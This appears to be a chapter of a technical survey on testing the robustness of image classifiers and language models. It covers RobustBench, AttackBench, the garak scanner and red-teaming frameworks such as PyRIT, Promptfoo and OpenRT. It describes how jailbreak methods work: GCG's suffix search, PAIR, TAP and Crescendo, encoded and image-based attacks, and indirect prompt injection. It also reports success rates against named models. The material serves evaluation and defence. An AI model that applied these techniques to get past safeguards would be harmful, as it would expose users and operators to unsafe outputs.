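*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude roughly the three kinds of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. They make AutoAttack's results more reliable, but they also exclude from the ranking most randomised defences and defences that clean the image in a loop.

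The CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking included the following entries in April 2026. They are ranked by the last column, which gives the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

| Rank | Classifier | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse, a defence added after training | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
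| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | PGD adversarial training, the 2018 original | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leading entry dates from 2024. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but it scores slightly below the same network without the defence when tested using APGD with BPDA, the 2018 remedy for shattered gradients. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse's accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, just behind the leader's 42.66%.

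The Neural ODE entry lost 7 points to adversarial examples made by attacking the network it was built from. In both cases AutoAttack had made the added defence look more effective than it was. The developers of RobustBench invite outside researchers to submit such attacks, and the ranking flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

The ranking also makes it hard to see how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost in making a classifier robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for giving no undefended baselines. The CIFAR-10 table does contain one, but it is a much smaller network than the leader, so the 1.1-point gap between them probably understates the loss. *VanillaBench* found that the gap between robust and undefended classifiers is narrowing but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

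### AttackBench

RobustBench compares classifiers under a fixed attack, whereas *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on a fixed set of classifiers. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with and without defences. The implementations came from six libraries, including Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, and from the attacks' original authors.

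AttackBench limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Each prediction and each gradient counted as one query, so an ordinary attack could take about 1,000 steps. AttackBench recorded the smallest successful change found at any point in the search, whereas many libraries return only the last image, which may be worse than an earlier one. For attacks that work within a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it also searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

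The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved on each image. It starts from a curve showing how robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the curve of the best combined results, $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best combined accuracy reaches zero. Then

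$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose a classifier labels two images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack finds are 0.02 and 0.04. The best curve is at 100% up to 0.02 and then at 50% up to 0.04, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.04 and $A^*$ is 0.03. If another attack needs a change of 0.03 for the first image and fails on the second, the area under its curve is 0.035. Its optimality is (0.04 − 0.035)/(0.04 − 0.03), or 50%. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%. An attack's final score for a dataset is its average over all classifiers.

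The ranking has separate lists for the L2, L-infinity, L0 (the number of values changed) and L1 (the sum of the sizes of all changes) norms.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% |
| L-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Members of the AttackBench team developed σ-zero and DDN, so those results would benefit from independent replication. Croce and Hein developed targeted APGD, and its first place supports their decision to use it in AutoAttack. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which is consistent with their diagnosis of PGD.

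The same attack could score very differently depending on the library. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. ART restarts the search from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so ART's version used up its queries before it could try small budgets. The gap might shrink with more queries, so the score doesn't prove that ART's formula is wrong. But a tester who uses the defaults and has limited computing time would get the weaker attack.

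The original code isn't always the best version either. On ImageNet with the L-infinity norm, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in AdvLib, another attack library, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made attacks crash, including one in Torchattacks and one in Foolbox. A crash is easier to notice than a weak default, which still produces a plausible number. In a 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advised testers to check an implementation before relying on it, especially for safety or regulatory purposes.

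### Checks that expose a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs. Each is a result that a working white-box attack shouldn't produce:

1. A single-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one such as PGD. The iterative search has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
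3. Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, as it did under Carlini-Wagner in Kim's comparison of libraries.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The third check is easy to run and catches many problems. It would immediately expose the rounded four-pixel classifier, since FGSM fails on it at every budget. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images in L2, even with no limit on the size of the change. The fifth sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, where APGD didn't get steadily stronger as its budget grew.

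The size of the gap between black-box and white-box results also matters. On eight of the nine classifiers of handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, which is black-box, beat every white-box attack in the bundle, mostly by less than 4 points. A gap this small suggests the white-box attacks need more steps or restarts. On the CIFAR-10 classifier where FAB failed completely, Square Attack beat the best white-box attack by 12 points, and a later attack with 30 restarts of Square cut the robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

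Some of this checking can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio, Sotgiu and colleagues, 2021) proposes six indicators that a program can compute from the attack's search, along with a fix for each type of failure. The paper tests them on more than 15 models.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Researchers began to treat Athalye and colleagues' five signs as a sufficient test for hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases. Their main concern was defences that add random noise inside the network.

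### Defences that a standard attack doesn't fit

Designers can also tailor a defence to a fixed attack. The recent dummy-class defence, for example, gives the classifier a second version of every label, so a cat-or-toaster classifier would have "cat", "toaster", "dummy cat" and "dummy toaster". Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards "dummy cat", which the classifier then reports as "cat". AutoAttack is designed to raise any other label's score above that of "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", so the attack can meet its objective while the final label remains correct.

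In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an attack that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy class together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading dummy-class defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under DAWA. The problem was AutoAttack's objective, so RobustBench's rules about gradients, randomness and optimization loops wouldn't necessarily exclude such a defence.

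Adapted attacks don't always defeat a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and decompress each image to remove the adversarial change. Adapted attacks defeated one of them, Hyperprior, which relied on gradient masking. Two versions that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. This is encouraging, but it depends on how good the adapted attacks were. At the larger budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one against one of the two versions, which suggests some gradient masking in that version too.

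Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, are also difficult to test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that the usual code computes incorrect gradients through the generator and that the tool DiffBreak corrects them. The review found no single procedure that works for ordinary, randomised and multimodal models and for agents.

### What a fixed norm leaves out

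Even a perfect attack would measure robustness only to the changes that its norm and budget allow. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks correctly labelled only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the types of image damage in that test set.

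Models look less robust when tested against several kinds of attack. *Auto-ART* describes the benchmark MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Every model's worst result was worse than random guessing, even where average robustness had improved.

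## What do scanners with ready-made prompts find in a language model?

Testers of language models often start with prompts that have already worked on another model, whereas an attack such as PGD computes a new adversarial example for each classifier. A scanner sends a large stock of these ready-made prompts to the target and counts the replies that a judge marks as failures. The main open-source scanner is garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), which NVIDIA maintains.

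### One garak probe from prompt to report

garak has four main components. A generator connects the tool to the target, which can be a hosted model, a local one or any web service that returns text. A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure, and a detector scores the replies. A buff alters prompts before they go out, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

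The package hallucination probe, for example, makes harmless requests for ordinary code and checks whether the reply uses a software package that doesn't exist. Such a mistake is a security problem because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice would then install that code.

Suppose the target is a coding assistant, and one prompt asks for Python code that converts a recipe from cups to grams. The run goes like this:

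1. garak loads the probe, which specifies the detectors to use.
2. If the tester has switched on a buff, garak makes altered copies of the prompt, perhaps one in lower case.
3. garak sends the prompt ten times by default, because a model's replies vary.
4. One reply imports a package called "cups2grams". The detector looks for that name on PyPI, doesn't find it, and gives the reply a high score.
5. The evaluator counts the reply as a hit. According to garak's *Scan evaluation* page, the default threshold is a score of 0.5.
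6. garak writes every prompt, reply and score to a report file, copies the hits to a separate log, and produces a summary as a web page.

If the probe has 20 prompts, the target gives 200 replies. If 14 of those are hits, the summary shows 186 of 200 replies passing and a failure rate of 7%, and it labels the row FAIL. A single hit is enough for that label, and 200 replies will often include one even if failures are rare, so the rate is more informative than the label.

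Once an attacker has registered "cups2grams", the reply becomes dangerous, but this detector's simple check for existence will pass it because the package now exists.

A hit doesn't always mean that the target produced something bad. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a dummy target that always returns an empty reply. This target fails some tests because they present a dubious claim and require the target to refute it.

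### What the probes look for

garak had more than 50 probe modules by May 2026, according to Suphi Cankurt's (2026) review of the tool. The table groups some of them by the failure they look for.

| Failure | Some of the probe families | What they try |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | dan, grandma, donotanswer | well-known jailbreaks, and plain requests that a model should refuse |
| Following the wrong instructions | promptinject, latentinjection, encoding, badchars | overriding instructions, some of them encoded or written with invisible characters |
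| Leaking data | leakreplay, xss | getting the target to repeat its training data, or to write output that sends private data to another site |
| Stating falsehoods | misleading, snowball, packagehallucination | false claims, questions too hard for the model, requests for code |
| Offensive or dangerous output | realtoxicityprompts, continuation, malwaregen | text that invites abuse, half-finished slurs, requests for malware |

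A more capable model can do worse on some of these tests. In an old example from NVIDIA, only two kinds of encoded prompt worked on a small GPT-3 model, while many more worked on ChatGPT. This is probably because a model must be able to decode a message before it can follow it.

Derczynski and colleagues say that garak doesn't test the wider system for problems such as poor access controls. The consultancy Rubinlake reports in *Garak Evaluar*, its assessment of the tool, that garak has only a few prompt injection tests for applications that answer from a collection of documents.

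### Probes that react to the target

Most of the families in the table send the same prompts whatever the target replies. The attack generation module, atkgen, instead uses a model to write its prompts. Derczynski and colleagues built this attacker model from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, kept the exchanges that led to toxic replies, and trained GPT-2 to write the human side.

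They tested atkgen on seven models by holding short conversations with each and scoring the replies with a toxicity classifier. It found toxic replies from all seven, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open model. GPT-4's rate was 2.9%. With only about 100 replies per model, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a couple of replies, so it is only weak evidence of which model was safer.

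atkgen's training data was also stale. The conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset that other developers had used to train their models *not* to give such replies. garak therefore saves successful attacks from its own scans, and a user can retrain the attacker model on them. In 2026, NVIDIA still called atkgen a prototype, with toxicity as its only goal.

Newer releases of garak have added stronger attacker models. Version 0.15.0, from May 2026, added GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), which plans an attack over several turns and makes up to five attempts per goal by default. It also added a probe for agents that use tools, but the default scan does not include this probe.

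Other recent changes affect the reports more than the attacks. Version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates, according to Cankurt. Version 0.16.0 followed in August 2026 and version 0.17.0 in September. Rubinlake reports that 0.17.0 can group results by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.

### How to read a garak score

garak's *FAQ* asks whether the results have scientific validity and answers "No". A higher pass rate is better, but the scores from different probes aren't on a common scale. A model that passes 95% of one probe and 60% of another may be weaker on the first, if nearly every other model passes 99% of it.

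To give some context, garak compares the target's pass rate with those of a reference group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* page explains the calculation:

$$Z = \frac{\text{target's pass rate} - \text{group's mean pass rate}}{\text{group's standard deviation}}$$

If the reference group passes 90% of a probe on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a target that passes 94% gets a Z-score of +1, which garak labels better than average. On a harder probe, where the group averages 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that passes 50% also gets +1, although half the attacks succeed. A good Z-score doesn't mean that a model is safe to deploy. The group also leans towards models with open weights, because they are the easiest to test, so it may be a poor guide to how a model compares with the best commercial ones.

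The detectors make mistakes too. Some look for keywords, and others are trained classifiers. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page describes how the developers check them against labelled replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

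For example, if 20 of 200 replies are real failures and a detector flags 25 replies, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. This means that 40% of the flagged replies are false alarms and the detector misses a quarter of the failures. Its F1 score is 0.67, and garak classes any score above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good".

The false alarms matter more as the target model gets safer. If a better model produced only 2 real failures in 200 replies, the same detector would still flag about 11 harmless ones. Most of the hits would be wrong, so somebody has to read them before reporting a problem. Some detectors have no F1 score because the developers haven't yet tested them on labelled data.

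### Giskard's tests from a description

garak's fixed prompts are the same for a bank's chatbot and a library's. Giskard, an open-source Python library from a French company of the same name, can adapt its tests to the application. The tester writes a short description of what the application does. For several kinds of failure, a language model then derives requirements from the description, writes inputs that might make the application break them, and judges the replies against them.

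A chatbot that answers questions about a library's catalogue might be required never to recommend a book that doesn't exist. A tester could ask it for the sequel to a novel that never had one, and the chatbot would fail if it made up a title. A general suite is unlikely to include that question.

Tests are harder to repeat when a language model writes the requirements, since it may write different ones next time. It can also miss something important. If the description doesn't mention that the chatbot can see members' borrowing records, the model may not test whether the chatbot reveals them.

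Besides generating requirements, the scan in Giskard's library runs fixed prompt injection tests. The company's commercial platform, Giskard Hub, offers many of the same attacks as garak. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* page lists GOAT and questions from DoNotAnswer, a public dataset of requests that models should refuse. An earlier copy of the page also lists Crescendo, which moves towards a forbidden topic in small steps over several turns. Giskard and garak therefore overlap a good deal, and Giskard mainly adds the tests based on the description.

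### CyberSecEval's rules for generated code

Meta released CyberSecEval in December 2023 to measure whether language models write insecure code and whether they are willing to help with cyberattacks. Brokman and colleagues compared it with garak, Giskard and PyRIT. CyberSecEval's best-known test gives the model an ordinary programming task, with no attacker involved, and checks whether the code it writes is insecure.

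The judge is a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The original version had 189 rules covering 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. For example, if a developer asks for a Python function that stores members' passwords and the model uses MD5, an outdated hash function, a rule might flag it.

Meta's researchers created the tasks by running the rules over open-source code to find insecure passages. They then gave the model either the lines just before such a passage or a written request for the same code. Because the tasks come from places where human programmers had made a mistake, the resulting rate doesn't show how often a model writes insecure code in general.

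The models that Meta tested in 2023 produced insecure code in about 30% of cases, and the models that were better at programming did so more often. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the rules for detecting insecure code had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. If those figures held for the whole test, the true rate would have been closer to 36%.

This rule-based judge takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, which a language model may not. But it only matches patterns, so it may flag MD5 in a program that uses it harmlessly to find duplicate photographs, and it is likely to miss a function that doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see a file.

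The second version, from 2024, added tests for prompt injection and for misuse of a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes. The third, also from 2024, added tests for automated social engineering, such as personalised phishing messages, and for offensive cyber operations. The fourth, from 2025, tests whether a model can repair vulnerable software and analyse malware. The project is now closer to a general set of cybersecurity benchmarks than to a scanner for applications.

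### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

A benchmark such as HarmBench or JailbreakBench fixes the goals and the judge but lets researchers choose the attack. Each goal is a short description of something a model should refuse to produce. Researchers test a new jailbreak method by running it on every goal and using the standard judge to count the successes. A scanner, by contrast, comes with the prompts already written.

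HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has 510 goals, of which 110 involve images. Its main judge is a Llama 2 model trained for the purpose, and a separate check looks for copied text in replies to the copyright goals. The researchers also fixed the length of the replies, because a longer reply is more likely to contain something that the judge counts as a success. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked on every target and no defence stopped every attack.

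JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues (2024), is smaller, with 100 harmful goals. It adds 100 harmless requests on matching topics to catch models that refuse too much. It also collects the exact prompts each attack produced, so other researchers can check claimed results. Its first leaderboard covered four models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest.

The success rates of scanners and benchmarks aren't comparable, because garak counts replies and a benchmark normally counts goals.

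Testers can still use the goals to test newer models with newer attacks. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco ran an automated jailbreak method on 50 goals from HarmBench. The method succeeded on all 50 against DeepSeek R1, then a new reasoning model, and on 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, even with only 50 goals. The 100% figure is imprecise, though, because a model that resisted 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 50.

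*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) groups garak with HarmBench as an early standardised evaluation of harmful behaviour. But garak's developers, Derczynski and colleagues, call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user configures the scan differently.

### When a fixed suite is worth running

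Fixed prompts are most useful for comparing a system with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a team rewrites a system prompt to make its chatbot friendlier. If the chatbot used to resist a set of encoded prompts and now follows them, the new system prompt is the likely cause. An attacker model would have written different prompts each time, so the team couldn't tell whether the chatbot had become weaker or the attack had improved. Fixed prompts also take less computation because the test doesn't run an attacker model, although a full garak scan can still take hours.

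The comparison works only if the suite stays the same too. garak's probes change between releases, and Rubinlake advises against relying on pass rates more than six months old. A team should record the version of garak it uses and repeat the old scan after upgrading.

Small changes may also be noise. If the failure rate on the package probe rose from 7% to 12%, with 200 replies each time, the difference would be less than two standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

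The strongest argument against fixed suites is that public prompts become less useful over time. Developers can train a model to refuse them, and may do so by accident when the prompts appear in text collected from the web. Derczynski and colleagues call this dataset rot, in which scores keep rising while less of the dataset reflects current attacks. Rubinlake makes the same point about the old "DAN" jailbreaks, which many models have learned to resist. A model that passes them may still fail against a new attack. A suite containing only RedQueen, for example, would have made Grok 4.1 Fast look far safer than it did under X-Teaming.

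Benchmarks with fixed goals should become outdated more slowly than ready-made prompts, because a new attack can make a model fail again on an old goal. But a developer can train a model specifically to refuse the published goals, which may make it look safer on those goals than on similar unpublished requests.

One remedy is to keep adding prompts. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a scanner built on garak, with 179 community probes and six from a programme that pays researchers for new attacks. Mozilla plans to add more as it discloses them, but model providers can block an attack once it is disclosed. Mozilla keeps nearly 500 undisclosed probes for paying customers, which are probably a better test of a current model.

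New prompts don't help if the suite is testing for the wrong things. Bohacek and colleagues looked for gaps in ten ordinary benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of concepts, and found 314 that none of the benchmarks covered. Among the least covered was how an assistant should keep professional boundaries when asked to role-play. None of the ten was an attack suite, but attack suites could easily have similar gaps, since nobody can tell from an overall score what a suite leaves out.

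The riddle chatbot could pass every probe in garak and still reveal the answer, "candle", because no general suite tests for that secret. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* lets a tester choose which behaviours to test for a particular application, but only from a shared list. For the riddle, the tester would have to write a new probe, which is a small job in garak. It requires a Python class with a stated goal and a few prompts that ask for the answer in different ways, plus a detector that searches the replies for "candle".

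## How do red-teaming frameworks create new attacks during a test?

A red-teaming framework can look for the riddle chatbot's secret without a hand-written probe. The tester describes the goal in plain words, such as "get the chatbot to reveal today's answer", and an attacker model writes prompts, reads the replies and tries again. The open-source frameworks PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and OpenRT can do this.

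### How the loop works

The attacker model begins with instructions that explain its role and the goal. After each reply from the target, the judge scores the reply, often with a short explanation. The attacker model then uses the reply, the score and any explanation to write its next prompt.

The judge matters more here than in a scan with fixed prompts, because its scores guide the search. Suppose the riddle bot refuses one prompt but answers another with the hint that the object "gets shorter as it works". A pass-or-fail judge would mark both replies as failures. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 might give them 1 and 5, so the attacker model could then build on the second prompt. A wrong score can send the search in the wrong direction or end it too early.

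The result also depends on the attacker model. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a page of PyRIT's documentation, recommends one without content moderation, because a moderated model may refuse to write the attacks. If the attacker model keeps refusing or writes weak attacks, the target will look safer than it is.

One of Microsoft's examples, a two-turn attempt to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail, shows how easily a short run can waste its turns. The attacker model's first prompt requested a fiery drink, and the target replied with a recipe for a spicy margarita. The second prompt named the weapon, and the target refused. With no turns left, the attack failed. The example also uses the target to judge its own replies, which is convenient for a demonstration, but a tester should normally use a separate judge.

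### PAIR, TAP and Crescendo

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, uses an attacker model to revise one prompt repeatedly. Each version goes to the target as the first message of a new conversation, so only the attacker model has a record of earlier attempts. A bad first idea can use up all the allowed attempts. If the attacker model starts by posing as the editor of a puzzle site, it may keep refining that story when a different approach would have worked. Chao and colleagues therefore ran many short lines of revision in parallel.

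TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), by Mehrotra and colleagues, also from 2023, tries several ideas at once and drops the weak ones. In one round against the riddle bot, TAP might take its three best prompts and ask the attacker model for four revisions of each, giving 12 new prompts. The judge first removes any that are off-topic, perhaps four that only ask how candles are made. The target answers the other eight, the judge scores the replies, and the best three prompts go into the next round.

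The first pruning step saves calls to the target, and the second keeps the tree from growing without limit. If TAP keeps at most $w$ prompts, writes $b$ revisions of each and runs for $d$ rounds, it sends the target at most $w \times b \times d$ prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues used $w = 10$, $b = 4$ and $d = 10$, which allows up to 400 prompts per goal.

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, spreads the request over a conversation. An attack on the riddle bot might start with which household objects make good riddles, move to which of those objects people used before electric light, and then to which one fits today's riddle best. Each question builds on the target's last reply, and the early ones are harmless on their own.

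When the target refuses, PyRIT's version of Crescendo backtracks and tries a different approach, up to a limit the tester sets. An application that blocks users after a refusal would allow a real attacker fewer retries than this test does.

The judge can score a reply too highly. In Microsoft's example of Crescendo, the goal is to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. The attacker model sent a question about the history of lock picking and then one about modern tools. The judge gave the second reply the maximum score, although much of that reply is a general overview of tools and techniques.

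Tools differ in which of these attacks they class as "multi-turn". Wang and colleagues class PAIR and TAP as single-turn in OpenRT, because the target sees one message at a time. DeepTeam lists its similar attacks, Linear Jailbreaking and Tree Jailbreaking, as multi-turn. A tester should check whether the target keeps the earlier messages, since that changes what the test measures.

### GCG

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), by Zou and colleagues (2023), doesn't need an attacker model. It is a white-box attack that adds a suffix to the request and searches for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make a compliant reply most likely. The tester chooses how such a reply would begin. For the riddle, that could be "The answer to today's riddle is". Writing $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $t$ for the chosen opening, GCG minimises

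$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid q, s)$$

If the suffix has 20 tokens and the model knows 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token. Trying them all at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist:

1. Compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible token would lower the loss at each position.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
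3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model to find the true loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a token is a large one, so many swaps that look good according to the gradient turn out to be useless.

A low loss doesn't prove that the attack worked. The riddle bot might begin with the chosen words and continue with "something I'm not allowed to share", so a judge still has to read the whole reply.

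GCG needs the weights, but a tester can run it on an open model and send the finished suffix to a closed one. Zou and colleagues found that some suffixes transfer between models. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them fairly easy to filter. A common filter measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a language model rates as likely at each point in the text. Random tokens have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

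### PyRIT

PyRIT is a set of parts that a tester can combine. For the riddle test, the parts might be:

- a target, which is the chatbot's web address
- an attack, such as Crescendo with a limit of ten turns
- a converter, which changes each prompt before it goes out, for example by translating it into Welsh
- a scorer, which asks a model whether the reply reveals that the answer is a candle

To compare two attacks fairly, the tester can replace Crescendo with TAP and leave everything else unchanged. The tester can also stack converters, for example by rephrasing a prompt and then turning it into a Word document. The number of combinations grows quickly, since even five converters give 20 ordered pairs.

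A target in PyRIT can be something other than a language model. To test for indirect prompt injection, Microsoft suggests using a storage account as one target and an application that reads from it as another. PyRIT puts hidden instructions in the storage account and checks how the application responds.

PyRIT includes multi-turn attacks that don't adapt to the target's replies. Some send a fixed series of prompts, or ask for the answer in pieces so that no single message looks unsafe. Another interrupts the target while it is streaming its reply. These attacks don't need an attacker model, so they cost less and are easier to repeat.

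According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT* assessment, version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 with a new system for registering attacks, targets, converters and scorers, plus some techniques from garak. Version 1.1.0 followed in September, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on PyPI lists version 1.2.1. PyRIT now includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface as well as the Python framework. Old tutorials may use the term "orchestrator", which was the name for an attack in earlier versions.

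### Promptfoo

Promptfoo creates attacks by combining plugins with strategies. According to its *Architecture* page, a plugin generates adversarial inputs for one kind of vulnerability, such as exposing personal data, and a strategy determines how to deliver them to the target. If five plugins write ten inputs each and the tester chooses four strategies, the test has 200 combinations of input and strategy.

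Promptfoo's plugins use a language model to write attacks tailored to the application, based on its system prompt and the tester's description. Webster's *Promptfoo vs Garak* gives the example of a human resources chatbot, where the attacks include a request for a whole team's salaries and a message from somebody who claims to be the chief executive.

This is close to what Giskard does, and it has the same weakness: the plugins may miss whatever the description leaves out.

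Webster also recommends Promptfoo for frequent testing during development, with a small set of tests on every proposed code change and a full scan each night. To compare versions, a team should save one set of generated inputs and reuse it.

Webster is Promptfoo's chief executive, and parts of his comparison are out of date. He describes garak as limited to single-turn attacks, but it now includes GOAT, a multi-turn attack.

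### DeepTeam

DeepTeam, from Confident AI, similarly separates "vulnerabilities" from "attacks". Its PyPI page for version 1.0.9, *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, lists over 50 vulnerabilities and over 20 attacks. Each vulnerability supplies a basic harmful request and a judge that checks for the corresponding failure. An attack then makes the request harder to refuse. The simplest attacks rewrite the request once, for example as a poem or in Base64 encoding. Linear Jailbreaking, Tree Jailbreaking and Crescendo Jailbreaking query the target repeatedly in a loop.

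Unlike Promptfoo, DeepTeam doesn't ask for a description of the application, which makes it quick to set up. Confident AI's reason is that malicious users won't have a description either, but real attackers can read a company's website and spend days learning what its chatbot does. A tester can make up for the missing description by defining a custom vulnerability, such as "reveals the answer to today's riddle".

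DeepTeam's judge gives only a pass or a fail, with reasons. A score of 1 is a pass, so a high pass rate means a safer target, unlike a high attack success rate. DeepTeam runs on the tester's computer, but its standard setup uses an OpenAI model and needs an OpenAI key. A company with confidential prompts may want a local model instead.

### Attacks that use images

An attacker can target a model that accepts pictures through images as well as text. OpenRT includes one white-box image attack, which changes pixel values within an L-infinity budget much as PGD does, and nine black-box attacks that use images in other ways.

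FigStep, one of the simplest, draws the request as text inside an image, in case the model's safety training covers typed requests better than those shown in images. MML encodes the request in the image and uses the typed prompt to explain how to decode it. HIMRD splits a request between the image and the text so that neither part looks harmful alone. IDEATOR uses an attacker model to write the text and a description for an image generator, then revises both after seeing the target model's reply.

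Wang and colleagues tested these nine attacks on ten models. Averaging their figures by type gives a success rate of 39% for the image attacks and 45% for the text attacks, so the image attacks weren't more successful in general. Wang and colleagues concluded that pictures frequently get past safety measures designed for text, which is true of some attacks. IDEATOR succeeded on 77% of goals on average and MML on 72%, but FigStep on only 13%.

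### OpenRT's test of 20 models

OpenRT, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, came out in January 2026 with 37 attacks. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models with it and reported a mean attack success rate of 49.14%. The attacks used HarmBench's standard set of 200 goals. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the attacker model, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

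The results cover 35 of the 37 attacks for the ten models that accept images and 26 for the ten text models. They leave out GCG and the white-box image attack. The published averages for the 20 models have a mean of about 48.5%, slightly below the reported figure.

This table shows some of the results. The last column is an average over every model that faced the attack.

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | All models |
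|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% | 99% |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 47.5% | 90.5% | 89% |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 79% |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 13.0% | 80.0% | 76% |
| MML (image) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 72% |
| TAP | 11.0% | 8.0% | 81.0% | 57% |
| Crescendo | 32.5% | 9.0% | 41.0% | 44% |
| RedQueen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Mean of all 35 attacks | 22.94% | 13.44% | 40.9% | |

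Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average of the 20 models and GPT-5.2 the second lowest. DeepSeek-V3.2's was 72.46%.

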